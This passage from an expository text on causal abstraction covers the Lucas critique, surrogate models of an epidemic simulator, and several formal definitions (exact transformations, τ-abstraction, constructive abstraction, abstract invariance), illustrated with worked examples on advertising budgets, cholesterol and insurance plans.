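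Lucas demonstrated this with a small model of producers who sell the same good in many separate markets. Each producer sees the price in their own market. If it rises, the cause may be stronger local demand, which makes it worth producing more, or a general rise in prices, which does not. Producers cannot tell which, so they attribute part of any unexpected rise to local demand. Averaged over all the markets, this gives

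output gap = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal trend, and unemployment tends to be low when it is high. The number k depends on how confidently producers can read their own price:

k = b × R/(R + G)

Here R is the variance of prices between markets, G is the variance of the general price level around what people expect, and b measures how strongly producers respond to a price rise they know is local.

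Suppose that b = 1 and R = G, so that k = 1/2, and that prices have for years risen by 2% on average, which is what everyone expects. An economist who plots output against inflation finds a stable line:

output gap = inflation/2 − 1

The line predicts that inflation of 6% will keep output 2% above trend. If the government raises inflation to 6% without warning, output does rise by 2% at first. Once people expect 6%, the gap is 1/2 × (6 − 6) = 0. New data will then fall on a line with the same slope but an intercept of −3 instead of −1.

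The slope can change as well. If the new policy also makes the general price level more erratic, so that G rises to three times R, k falls to 1/4. Producers have learned that a higher price in their own market probably reflects inflation, so they respond to it less.

Adding past inflation to the equation does not fix the problem. Suppose that 60% of each year's inflation tends to carry over into the next, and that people take this into account. The fitted equation then has a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. Economists commonly added such coefficients to find the "long-run" effect, which here is 0.2. A permanent rise of four percentage points in inflation would therefore seem to raise output permanently by 0.8%. In Lucas's model the true long-run effect is zero, because a policy that raises average inflation also changes the constant in the equation. Most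 major models of the time had failed simulated tests of the claim that permanent inflation leaves average unemployment unchanged, but Lucas concluded that such tests were irrelevant to the claim.

Expectations can also make a policy more powerful than a fitted model suggests. Lucas considered a tax credit for companies that buy machinery, which an earlier study had assumed companies would treat as permanent. If companies know that the credit usually lasts one year and then disappears for about five, they have a reason to buy while it lasts. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that introducing the temporary credit would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as introducing a permanent one. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller in practice because companies would adjust more slowly than the calculation assumed.

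The missing causal fact in both examples is that a policy influences what people expect, and their expectations influence what they do. The intervention therefore has to be described precisely. "Set inflation to 6%" could mean a surprise lasting one year or an announced rule for the next twenty, and the old line gives the right answer only for the surprise. Lucas thought economists had some hope of predicting responses to announced, well-understood rules, but that if a government changed course without explanation, people would learn of the change gradually and in ways economists could not predict.

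Lucas's examples prove that a well-fitting relation can fail in this way, but they do not prove that changed expectations caused any particular failure. He noted that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation of his day but missed the unfavourable shift that followed. Keynesian economists disputed how much of the simultaneous rise in inflation and unemployment in the 1970s his argument could explain.

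### Simulated epidemics with and without lockdowns

Government policies are hard to test repeatedly, but researchers can run any policy in a simulator as often as they like. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated policies to compare a detailed epidemic simulator with simple models meant to replace it. Such models, called surrogates, are useful because detailed simulators can be slow. The surrogates in this paper ran about three times as fast as the simulator.

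The low-level model is an agent-based simulator, which represents every person separately. People occupy the cells of a square grid, and each is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, each infected neighbour passes on the disease with probability a, so a susceptible person with n infected neighbours catches it with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If a = 0.2 and two neighbours are infected, the probability is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Infected people recover at random, and recovered people eventually become susceptible again. A lockdown starts between steps 5 and 10 and sets a to zero for five steps.

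The state map counts how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered at each step, and discards their positions on the grid. The surrogates predict only these three counts. Dyer and colleagues built three kinds:

- **Equations.** The standard differential equations for an epidemic, which treat the population as thoroughly mixed.
- **Recurrent network.** A neural network that reads the settings step by step and has no built-in knowledge of epidemics.
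- **Hybrid.** A recurrent network that takes the output of the equations and corrects it.

The infection probability on a grid is a different quantity from the infection rate in a mixed population, so each surrogate had an additional neural network that translated the simulator's settings into the surrogate's. Training adjusted this network and the surrogate together.

Dyer and colleagues trained one version of each surrogate on 1,000 simulator runs without lockdowns, and another on 1,000 runs that included some with lockdowns and some without. They then tested the surrogates on new runs of both sorts. The errors below are average squared differences from the simulator's counts, on a common scale, and each is the median of five repeats.

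| Surrogate | Training runs | Error on tests without lockdowns | Error on tests with and without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | No lockdowns | 4.36 | 22.4 |
| Equations | Some lockdowns | 18.4 | 8.15 |
| Recurrent network | No lockdowns | 2.95 | 49.4 |
| Recurrent network | Some lockdowns | 4.13 | 3.48 |
| Hybrid | No lockdowns | 2.52 | 18.5 |
| Hybrid | Some lockdowns | 3.59 | 3.35 |

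For every surrogate, choosing the version with the lower error on ordinary epidemics means choosing the wrong one. For example, the recurrent network trained without lockdowns has a lower error than its counterpart on ordinary epidemics, but its error is 14 times as large when the tests include lockdowns.

Dyer and colleagues say that training on lockdowns slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary epidemics. This is a fair description of the two surrogates with recurrent networks, but for the surrogate that uses the equations alone, the error on ordinary epidemics more than quadruples. Its only adjustable part is the translation of settings, so it may be too rigid to match the simulator both with and without lockdowns.

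These errors could mislead a government about which policy to choose. In one example, a lockdown at step 7 sharply reduces infections in the simulator, but the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicts that infections will rise for a while and then return to roughly their usual course. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than none, so "no lockdown" should rank worst. The recurrent network trained without lockdowns never ranked it worst in five repeats, and once ranked it best. None of the surrogates trained with lockdowns ranked it best, although the equations failed to rank it worst in two of the five repeats.

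The researchers chose the settings of every run, so no hidden common cause can explain these failures. An earlier version of the paper, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), acknowledges that "observational" is a misnomer for the runs without lockdowns, since those runs also fix the infection probability and the other settings. But the settings never changed during those runs, so the surrogates had no examples of transmission stopping halfway through an epidemic, and they extrapolated badly. A model fitted to data from interventions can therefore still mispredict a kind of intervention that the data leave out.

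The same pattern appeared in a second simulator, of grass, sheep and wolves, where the intervention reintroduced bears. On tests with this intervention, the recurrent network had an error of 3.30 when it was trained without the bears and 1.65 when it was trained with them. Both studies compare surrogates with simulators, so they do not show whether the simulators are right about real epidemics or ecosystems.

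### From symptom to experiment

Better measures of fit are unlikely to catch such errors. Méloux and colleagues built six controlled experiments in which a faulty high-level model either matches the observations as well as a valid one or fails only under particular interventions. No measure based on observations alone consistently distinguished the faulty models from the valid ones. For each kind of error, the table lists an experiment that would expose it, where feasible and ethical.

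| Symptom | Cause | Experiment that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| X predicts Y, but setting X does not change Y | A hidden variable influences both | Set X at random and see whether Y still varies with it |
| Current users of a treatment do well, but new users do badly | The records begin after the early harm, or users differ from non-users | Choose at random who starts, and follow everyone from the first day |
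| A known danger seems to protect people | People already respond to the danger, and the model leaves out their response | Vary the response among people who face the same danger |
| A stable relation shifts once a policy relies on it | The policy changes what people expect | Introduce the policy as an announced rule, and measure the relation again after people have adjusted |
| A surrogate matches ordinary runs but misjudges a new policy | Its training runs never included that kind of policy | Run the policy in the detailed simulator and compare the summarised results |

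## Stating the test: two routes to the same answer

We can fairly compare a simple model's prediction with the outcome in a richer system only if both are in the same terms and concern the same intervention. The state map τ translates the low-level outcome into the high-level model's terms. The intervention map ω (omega) matches a low-level intervention to the corresponding high-level one.

As Beckers and Halpern describe it, two routes then lead from a low-level intervention to a high-level answer:

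1. **Intervene, then summarise.** Carry out the intervention in the low-level model, which gives a distribution over low-level states. Apply τ to those states to get a distribution over high-level states.
2. **Translate, then predict.** Use ω to find the corresponding high-level intervention, carry it out in the high-level model, and read off the distribution that it predicts.

The high-level model passes if both routes give the same distribution for every allowed intervention. These interventions usually include doing nothing, in which case the observational distributions must match too. Few real models match perfectly, so researchers often measure how far a model is from passing the exact test.

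### A worked example with averages

Suppose a firm spends W₁ and W₂ on two advertisements, and these determine its extra sales Z₁ and Z₂ in two towns:

Z₁ = W₁ + 2W₂  
Z₂ = 2W₁ + W₂

The firm can set both budgets, fix the sales in both towns (by limiting its stock, say), do both of these, or do nothing. A manager wants a model with only two variables, the mean of the budgets and the mean of the sales. The state map takes the two averages, and ω translates a setting of both budgets into a setting of their mean. The proposed high-level model is

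mean Z = 3 × mean W

The intervention do(W = (1, 0)) spends one unit on the first advertisement and nothing on the second. On the first route, sales are 1 and 2, so mean Z is 1.5. On the second route, the intervention becomes do(mean W = 0.5), and the high-level model predicts 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Spending the unit on the second advertisement instead gives sales of 2 and 1, which also average 1.5. The two routes agree for every pair of budgets because (Z₁ + Z₂)/2 = (3W₁ + 3W₂)/2, which is three times mean W. They also agree when the firm fixes its sales, because fixing sales doesn't change the budgets in either model.

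Now suppose the second advertisement works better in the second town, so that Z₂ = 2W₁ + 2W₂. Spending the unit on the first advertisement still gives sales of 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. Spending it on the second gives sales of 2 and 2, with a mean of 2. Both interventions translate into do(mean W = 0.5), so the high-level model must predict the same mean sales for both. No coefficient or curve can make that prediction match both results, because mean sales depend on how the budget is split between the advertisements, and the mean budget leaves that out.

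We can see the difference by writing the equations as Z = AW, where A is a table of coefficients with a row for each effect and a column for each cause.

| | A | Column sums | Mean Z after W = (1, 0) | Mean Z after W = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | [[1, 2], [2, 1]] | 3 and 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second case | [[1, 2], [2, 2]] | 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 2 |

A column sum is how much one unit of a cause changes the sum of the effects. If the column sums are equal, total sales don't depend on how the firm divides its money, so the mean budget is enough to predict mean sales.

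The same reasoning gives the coefficient for any number of causes and effects. Suppose there are n causes and m effects, and that every column of A sums to a. Then

mean Z = (1/m) × (sum of all the effects)  
= (1/m) × a × (W₁ + … + Wₙ)  
= (a·n/m) × mean W

The last step works because the sum of the causes is n times their mean. If the effects also have their own outside inputs, the average of those inputs is added. In the firm's case, a = 3 and n = m = 2, so the coefficient is 3.

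The firm's example is a special case of a theorem by Rubenstein and colleagues, but they give the coefficient as a/m instead of a·n/m. *Pragmatism and Variable Transformations in Causal Modelling* (Weichwald, 2019) repeats the error, while Beckers and Halpern give the correct coefficient. The error comes from treating the sum of the causes as their mean, and it would halve the firm's predicted sales. It doesn't affect the theorem's main claim, that a model of the averages predicts interventions correctly if the column sums are equal.

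### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues call a high-level model that passes the test an exact transformation of the low-level model. Let P_L(i) be the distribution of low-level states after intervention i, and P_H(j) the distribution that the high-level model predicts after intervention j. Let τ(P) be the distribution of the summaries when τ summarises states drawn from P. The high-level model is an exact transformation under τ if there is a surjective and order-preserving map ω from the allowed low-level interventions to the allowed high-level ones, such that

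τ(P_L(i)) = P_H(ω(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i

The left side is the first route and the right side is the second.

"Surjective" means that every allowed high-level intervention is the translation of at least one low-level intervention. Without this condition, the high-level model could include do(mean W = 7) even if no low-level intervention corresponded to it, and its prediction for that intervention could not be checked. The condition also ensures that if people can carry out the low-level interventions, they can carry out the high-level ones too. Several low-level interventions may share a translation, as the two ways of spending one unit do. If ω had to be one-to-one, the high-level model would need as many interventions as the low-level one, which would limit how simple it could be.

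"Order-preserving" means that if intervention i comes before intervention j, then ω(i) must come before ω(j) or be the same intervention. One intervention comes before another if the second makes all the settings of the first and possibly more. For example, do(X₂ = 0) comes before do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0), and doing nothing comes before every other intervention.

Rubenstein and colleagues show what can happen without this condition. Their low-level model is

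X₁ = E₁  
X₂ = −E₁  
X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + E₃

We can read X₁ as the effect of the weather on the temperature of a room, and X₂ as the effect of an air conditioner that exactly cancels it. X₃ is then a thermometer reading, measured from its normal value, with an error of E₃. The state map keeps the total effect Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and the reading Y₂ = X₃. The high-level model is

Y₁ = F₁  
Y₂ = Y₁ + F₂

where F₁ has the same distribution as E₁, and F₂ the same as E₃. The map ω translates the three allowed low-level interventions as follows.

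| Low-level intervention | Total effect on temperature | Translation under ω |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Always 0 | do(Y₁ = 0) |
| Switch off the air conditioner, do(X₂ = 0) | Varies as E₁ does | Do nothing |
| Also shut out the weather, do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0) | Always 0 | do(Y₁ = 0) |

The two routes agree in every row, and ω is surjective. But this map sends leaving the room alone to the intervention do(Y₁ = 0), and it sends switching off the air conditioner, do(X₂ = 0), to doing nothing. The order condition rules the map out. Doing nothing comes before do(X₂ = 0) in the low-level model, so do(Y₁ = 0) would have to come before doing nothing in the high-level model, and it does not.

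The map must preserve the ordering of interventions, not just translate doing nothing into doing nothing. In another example from the same paper, X₁ is always 1 unless someone changes it, and X₂ varies. The map translates do(X₂ = 0) into do(Y₁ = 1), since X₁ + X₂ is then 1, and do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0) into do(Y₁ = 0). All the distributions agree. But in the low-level model, someone who has set X₂ to 0 can then also set X₁ to 0. The corresponding step in the high-level model would be to set Y₁ to 0 while still holding it at 1. An order-preserving map avoids such conflicts, so people can reason about a series of interventions in either model.

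The order condition also rules out one way to repair the second advertising example. A modeller could translate do(W = (0, 1)) into do(mean W = 0.5, mean Z = 2). The two routes would then agree, but only because the intervention sets mean sales to the correct value instead of leaving the high-level model to predict it. After setting its budgets to (0, 1), the firm can still fix sales at 5 in each town, but the high-level model can't add a matching intervention because it already holds mean sales at 2. So no exact model of these averages exists for the firm's allowed interventions. If nobody were allowed to fix sales, this translation would satisfy every condition of the definition.

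### Simplifications that are exact

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several common simplifications, including averaging and leaving out variables, are exact under stated conditions. A modeller can always drop a variable that affects nothing else in the model. In a model without causal loops, they can also drop any variable that no allowed intervention sets, as long as the remaining outside inputs are allowed to be correlated.

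In the earlier example, X and Y share an unrecorded cause, U, but do not influence each other. Dropping U gives an exact model in which X and Y have no arrow between them but their outside inputs are correlated. This model correctly predicts that setting X does not change Y. The researcher who explained the correlation between X and Y with an arrow from X to Y could have left out U and still been right by using correlated inputs instead.

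A third simplification replaces a process that changes over time with the state in which it settles. Suppose that each week two shops set their prices at half the other's price from the week before, plus 3. Both prices settle at 6. If someone holds the first shop's price at 10 every week, the second shop's price settles at 10/2 + 3 = 8. The high-level model has just two equations:

Y₁ = Y₂/2 + 3  
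Y₂ = Y₁/2 + 3

Under do(Y₁ = 10), it also gives Y₂ = 8. The equations form a loop, even though no price in the weekly process affects itself within the same week. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this works for linear processes whose outside inputs stay constant and that settle down under every allowed intervention. This gives one way to interpret causal models with loops.

Exact transformations can also be chained. If a model of brain regions is an exact transformation of a model of neurons, and a model of behaviour is an exact transformation of the model of brain regions, then the model of behaviour is an exact transformation of the model of neurons.

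All these results depend on which interventions are allowed. Suppose the firm in the first advertising example could set W₁ alone while W₂ continued to vary. Mean W would then vary too, so the intervention could not correspond to setting mean W to any particular value. It would not correspond to doing nothing either, unless it left the distribution unchanged.

### Why Beckers and Halpern wanted a stricter test

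Beckers and Halpern keep the two routes but argue that unrelated models can count as exact transformations of each other. For example, a model of a power station can be an exact transformation of a model of a heart. Suppose the outside inputs of each model are fixed at a single setting, so that each has only one possible outcome, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. If τ maps every state of the heart to the one state that the power station ever takes, both routes lead to that state. The same construction works in the other direction.

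Beckers and Halpern propose a stricter relation called τ-abstraction, which adds three requirements. One is that τ must be surjective, so every possible high-level state summarises some low-level state. The heart and the power station fail this requirement, because τ produces only one of the power station's many possible states. A weaker condition, which requires a match for every distribution of the low-level inputs, does not exclude this pair, although Beckers and Halpern say it excludes such pairs. The power station's inputs can stay at their single setting whatever the heart's inputs do.

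Another requirement is that the models agree for each setting of the outside inputs, and not only in their overall distributions. Consider a lamp wired to a switch, and a rival model in which the lamp is broken and never lights. If the outside input always leaves the switch off and nobody intervenes, both models predict a dark lamp every time. The model of the broken lamp is then an exact transformation of the model of the working one, with τ leaving every state as it is. To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern require a map that pairs each setting u of the low-level inputs with a setting u′ of the high-level inputs, such that

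τ(low-level state given u and i) = high-level state given u′ and ω(i)

for every allowed intervention i. If u turns the switch on, the working lamp lights. No input to the rival model can produce a lit lamp, so the rival fails. This condition contains no probabilities, so a convenient choice of distribution can no longer hide a difference between the equations. Every high-level setting u′ must also have at least one low-level partner.

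The remaining requirement is that τ determines ω. Beckers and Halpern show why this is needed with two models that can again be read as a switch and a lamp. In the wired model, the switch controls the lamp, while in the unwired model, the lamp has a separate supply and the switch does nothing. The only allowed interventions set the switch in the wired model, and set both the switch and the lamp to the same value in the unwired model. If ω translates "turn the switch on" into "turn the switch on and light the lamp", the two models agree for every setting of the outside inputs. The reverse translation also works, so each model passes as a simplification of the other, although the switch affects the lamp in only one of them.

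The rule for deriving ω from τ has three steps:

1. List all the low-level states in which the intervention's settings hold, whatever values the other variables take.
2. Apply τ to each of these states and collect the results.
3. Check whether the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain high-level settings hold. If so, those settings are the translation. If not, the low-level intervention has no translation.

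In the lamp example, τ leaves every state unchanged. The states with the switch on include one with the lamp lit and one with it dark, so "turn the switch on" translates into the same intervention, without setting the lamp. The unwired model therefore fails to predict that the lamp lights.

This rule also stops a modeller from writing the answer into the intervention. Setting W to (0, 1) makes mean W equal to 0.5, but step 1 lets the sales take any value, so the translation can only be do(mean W = 0.5). The second advertising example therefore fails even if interventions that fix the sales are not allowed.

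Under this rule, forcing the third voter to vote in favour in the model of 99 voters and two advertisements has no translation. The total for that voter's group can then be anything from 1 to 33, but not 0, so the intervention neither leaves every total possible nor fixes a single one. Setting all 33 votes in the group does have a translation, because it fixes the total.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

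Under τ-abstraction, a modeller can still choose which interventions to allow, as long as each has a translation. Strong abstraction removes this choice. The two routes must agree for every low-level intervention that has a translation, and every possible intervention on the high-level variables must be the translation of at least one of them.

A model can fail to meet the requirement that every high-level intervention be allowed. Suppose the low-level model describes a picture of 100 by 100 black and white pixels, and the high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and the black pixels in the left half. These halves overlap in the upper left quarter. To set the upper count to 2,500, we have to fix all 5,000 pixels in the upper half, including those in the overlap. If 1,000 of the black pixels are in the overlap, the left count can only lie between 1,000 and 3,500. No low-level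 intervention sets the upper count to 2,500 and leaves the left count free to take any value from 0 to 5,000. A τ-abstraction is still possible if we exclude impossible pairs of counts and allow only interventions that set both counts together. Beckers and Halpern point out that a single count of the black pixels in the two halves combined would give a strong abstraction.

A model can also fail because the two routes give different answers for an intervention that the modeller would have preferred to exclude. Another of their examples works like two houses that each have a generator and share a power line. A house has power if its generator or the line works. The high-level model records only which houses have power. If the two generators and the line each fail independently with probability 1/2, both houses are dark with probability 1/8. Cutting the line raises this probability to 1/4. With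 the line cut, the generators can still produce any combination of lit and dark houses, so the rule translates cutting the line into doing nothing. The high-level model would then have to predict both 1/8 and 1/4 for the same case.

The same problem affects the averages if we apply the definition literally. Setting W₁ to 1 still lets mean W take any value, because W₂ can be any number. The rule therefore translates this intervention into doing nothing, although the intervention generally changes the distribution of mean W. Beckers and Halpern overlooked this translation when they counted the averages as a strong abstraction.

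Beckers and Halpern do not regard strong abstraction as always necessary. An object's speed, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy, and a model of the two energies can be useful. Changing the mass alone changes both energies, yet the rule again translates this into no intervention on the energies. Beckers and Halpern therefore settle for a τ-abstraction that allows only interventions on all three quantities together.

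Constructive abstraction is strong abstraction that also requires τ to compute each high-level variable from a separate group of low-level variables. Low-level variables in no group are called unmapped variables and are treated as irrelevant to the high-level model. The voter example meets this condition because each voter belongs to one group and each group has its own total. In the power line example, the states of both houses depend on the line, so the condition fails.

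The condition also excludes some summaries that seem reasonable. For example, a low-level model might track the position of every molecule in a gas, while a high-level model records the density in each part of a room. Because molecules move, no fixed group of them determines the density near the window. A low-level model of the same gas that recorded the contents of each small region would have suitable groups.

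Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. They gave no example of a strong abstraction without separate groups, since neither the pixels nor the power line is a strong abstraction.

### Matching interventions upwards or downwards

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate these definitions in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. They show that all the definitions they consider use the same equation: running a low-level process and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ first and then running the high-level process. The definitions differ in which processes they compare and in how they match low-level processes to high-level ones.

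Exact transformations match interventions upwards, from a particular low-level intervention, such as do(W = (1, 0)), to its high-level translation. Researchers usually present constructive abstraction the same way, but Lorenz and Tull argue that it is more fundamentally a downward match, from a set of high-level variables, with no values specified, to the low-level variables to set. In the advertising example, "set mean W" becomes "set W₁ and W₂". τ then converts whatever budgets the firm chooses into the corresponding mean.

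Matching downwards avoids the difficulty with setting W₁ alone. Every low-level intervention in the test sets one or more whole groups, so we never have to translate an intervention on part of a group. The averages in the first advertising example therefore satisfy Lorenz and Tull's definition of constructive abstraction, as Beckers and Halpern intended.

The downward form also gives a checklist for the test. For each set of high-level variables, a researcher sets the matching groups to every possible combination of values and compares the two routes. The averages example has four sets to check: no variables, the budgets, the sales, and both. The high-level voting model has six variables (two advertisements, three group totals and the winner), so it has 2⁶ = 64 sets, most of them with many combinations of values.

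Lorenz and Tull prove that every constructive abstraction yields an exact transformation as long as τ can produce every high-level value. The converse does not hold, since an exact transformation need not have separate groups or cover every high-level intervention. They describe exact transformation as perhaps the weakest notion in the literature.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter notion, in which each high-level equation has to match its own part of the low-level model. Constructive abstraction requires only that the models as a whole give the same answers. They leave open how often real examples would satisfy the stricter version. They note that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation, so anyone who calls one model a causal abstraction of another has to say which definition they mean.

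## Choosing high-level variables that can be intervened on

A high-level variable can pass the test only if its effects don't depend on how someone sets it. The firm's mean budget failed once the second advertisement worked better in one town, because two ways of spending the same money then produced different sales. Spirtes and Scheines called an intervention ambiguous when it can correspond to several interventions on the underlying variables.

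Almost every intervention leaves some details unspecified. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of cataract surgery, which different surgeons perform at different times of day with slightly different equipment. A model can omit these details if they don't affect the outcomes it predicts.

### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this requirement the abstract invariance condition. Two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. Suppose the state map gives two low-level states, v₁ and v₂, the same summary. The condition then requires that

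τ_Y(f_Y(v₁, u)) = τ_Y(f_Y(v₂, u))

for every high-level variable Y and every setting u of the outside inputs. Here f_Y stands for the low-level equations that compute the group of variables behind Y, and τ_Y is the part of the state map that summarises this group.

Calories are a familiar case. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, imagine a food scientist who studies body mass index and replaces the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with

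calories = 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein

By this formula, 90 grams of carbohydrate and 40 grams of fat both supply 360 calories. The scientist may treat them as the same only if they have the same effect on body mass index. Total calories would be a poor summary in a study of blood sugar, which carbohydrate raises much more than fat does. So a variable can meet the condition in one model but not in another.

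The condition must hold for each setting of the outside inputs, which is stricter than what is needed to predict the effects of interventions. Suppose one drug cures half of all patients and another cures the other half. A model that merges them into "takes a drug" correctly predicts a cure rate of 1/2 for either one. It still violates the condition, because whether a given patient recovers depends on which drug they take. The stricter condition matters for counterfactual questions about a particular patient.

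Sums meet the condition when their parts have equal effects. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two independent causes, X₁ and X₂, that each follow N(0, 1):

X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + U₃

If someone sets X₁ to 3, the sum of the causes follows N(3, 1). A model that contains only the sum and X₃ then predicts X₃ correctly if we let a high-level intervention set the sum's distribution instead of a single value. The sum still fails Beckers and Halpern's definition of τ-abstraction, because their rule translates setting X₁ alone into doing nothing at the high level, as it did for setting one of the firm's two budgets.

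Checking the condition requires knowledge of the low-level equations, which researchers rarely have outside simulators and neural networks. Xia and Bareinboim note that people who use abstractions generally assume that it holds. They consider this assumption especially doubtful when a program compresses images or other large data into a few numbers. The condition fails if anything downstream depends on information that the compression discards.

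### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines's example of total cholesterol is the standard case in which the condition fails. Total cholesterol includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, which contributes to plaque in the arteries, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, which helps to clear it. Two diets could therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease. Trials of these diets would seem to contradict each other, although both could be correct.

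Jørgensen and colleagues put numbers on the example. They use a convenient scale on which cholesterol can be negative and heart disease is a continuous score:

LDL = U₁  
HDL = U₂  
heart disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + U₃

The three outside inputs are independent, and each follows N(0, 1). A researcher who records only total cholesterol and heart disease finds that the total has variance 1 + 1 = 2. Its covariance with heart disease is 2 − 1 = 1, so the fitted line has a slope of 1/2. Heart disease has variance 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, of which the line accounts for 1/2. The fitted model is

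heart disease = total/2 + V, with V distributed as N(0, 5.5)

This model exactly reproduces the joint distribution of total cholesterol and heart disease, and the system has no hidden confounders. The model predicts that raising average total cholesterol by 1 will raise the average heart disease score by 1/2.

| How the total rises by 1 | Actual change in heart disease | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
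| LDL rises by 1 | +2 | +1/2 |
| HDL rises by 1 | −1 | +1/2 |
| LDL and HDL each rise by 1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| LDL rises by 2 and HDL falls by 1 | +5 | +1/2 |

If a share s of the rise comes from LDL and the rest from HDL, the actual change is 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1. This equals the fitted model's prediction of 1/2 only when s = 1/2, meaning that LDL and HDL contribute equally to the rise.

That mixture depends on the population the researcher collected data from. LDL and HDL vary equally there, so when people's total is 1 above average, half of the excess comes from each, on average. The slope would change if HDL varied more, even if cholesterol had the same effects on the body. If HDL had a variance of 2, the slope would be (2 − 2)/3 = 0, and total cholesterol would look harmless. With a variance of 3, the slope would be (2 − 3)/4 = −1/4, and it would look protective.

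Someone who had never heard of LDL or HDL could still refute the fitted model by finding a drug that raises total cholesterol by 1 and heart disease by 2.

But a badly chosen experiment could seem to confirm the total-cholesterol model. Suppose half the patients in a trial take a drug that raises LDL by 1, and the other half take one that raises HDL by 1. Total cholesterol rises by 1 in both groups, and the average heart disease score over the whole trial rises by exactly 1/2, as the model predicts. Yet the average score rises by 2 in the LDL group and falls by 1 in the HDL group. A researcher who pooled the groups could detect the problem only from the variance of the scores, which would be 8.25 instead of the predicted 6.

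Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, does not help. The reversed model fits the same data with a slope of 1/6, so it predicts that raising the heart disease score by 1 raises total cholesterol by 1/6. Jørgensen and colleagues consider an action that raises LDL by 1/2, which raises the heart disease score by 1 and total cholesterol by 1/2, three times the predicted amount. This refutes the reversed model only if raising LDL counts as an intervention on heart disease, which the model's defenders could deny.

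### Splitting the variable or restricting the interventions

The most direct fix is to replace total cholesterol with separate variables for LDL and HDL. The model then predicts all four changes in the table correctly.

Splitting the variable means researchers need more measurements, and they may need to split it again. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, include a third component, very low-density lipoprotein (VLDL) cholesterol, which has little direct effect on the arteries but contributes to triglycerides, which are harmful. They point out that LDL and VLDL are hard to measure directly. Laboratories usually estimate VLDL from triglycerides, then calculate LDL from that estimate and measurements of HDL and total cholesterol. A model that leaves out total cholesterol may therefore still depend on measuring it.

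Alternatively, the modeller can keep total cholesterol and allow only interventions that raise or lower LDL and HDL equally. The fitted model passes the test exactly under these interventions, because they don't change the distribution of heart disease at each level of total cholesterol. But the model doesn't cover a drug that acts mainly on LDL. To find out whether a new drug is an allowed intervention, someone also has to measure its effects on LDL and HDL separately, which the simple model was supposed to make unnecessary.

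### Fixing a distribution over the ways of acting

Xia and Bareinboim propose a third repair, which they call a projected abstraction. It keeps the ambiguous variable, and setting that variable to a value means choosing at random among the low-level interventions the setting could correspond to.

Their example has two insurance companies that sell three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive.

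| Plan | Share of company A's sales | Share of company B's sales | Probability that a claim is approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cheap) | 40% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 (cheap) | 10% | 40% | 0.1 |
| 3 (expensive) | 50% | 50% | 0.9 |

Recording only whether a plan is cheap or expensive violates the abstract invariance condition, because "give this customer a cheap plan" could lead to an approval probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which cheap plan the customer gets.

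Xia and Bareinboim resolve the ambiguity by weighting each company's cheap plans by the proportions in which it already sells them. Four out of five of company A's cheap plans are plan 1, so a cheap plan from company A gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Company B's proportions are reversed, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

They prove that, under this reading of the interventions, anyone who knows the full low-level model can construct a high-level model that matches it on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question. The constructed model keeps the price of the customer's plan and treats the choice among the cheap plans as an outside input.

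One drawback is that the high-level model needs an extra arrow from the company to approval. In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so once we know the plan, knowing the company doesn't help us predict approval. But a cheap plan from company A is much more likely to pay than one from company B, so if we know only that the plan is cheap, knowing the company still helps.

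Xia and Bareinboim tested whether this arrow matters in practice. They used coloured pictures of handwritten digits, each with a label for its colour, and reduced every picture to whether it was light or dark. They then trained neural networks to estimate how this shade affects the label for a given digit. A network without an arrow from the digit to the label never learned the right answer. The error of a network with the arrow fell as it received more data, and this network did better than one that used the full pictures.

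Having to choose a distribution is another drawback, and Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that many choices are possible. If "a cheap plan" meant plan 1 or plan 2 with equal probability, both companies would have an approval probability of 0.5. Past sales are a reasonable guide if the companies will keep selling plans in the same proportions. If company A responded to a rush of customers by selling them mostly plan 2, the figure of 0.74 would be much too high.

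The same method makes the fitted cholesterol model correct. Let D be the difference LDL − HDL. The equation for heart disease then becomes

heart disease = total/2 + 1.5 × D + U₃

In the population the researcher observed, D follows N(0, 2) and is independent of the total. Suppose "set the total to t" means choosing D at random from this distribution and adjusting LDL and HDL to match. The average heart disease score is then t/2, as the fitted model predicts. The term 1.5 × D has a variance of 2.25 × 2 = 4.5, which is most of the unexplained variance of 5.5.

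This definition is consistent, but a drug that acts only on LDL does not set D in this way. A patient who takes such a drug needs a prediction for that drug, but the projected model gives a prediction for a random mixture.

### Writing the constraint into the model

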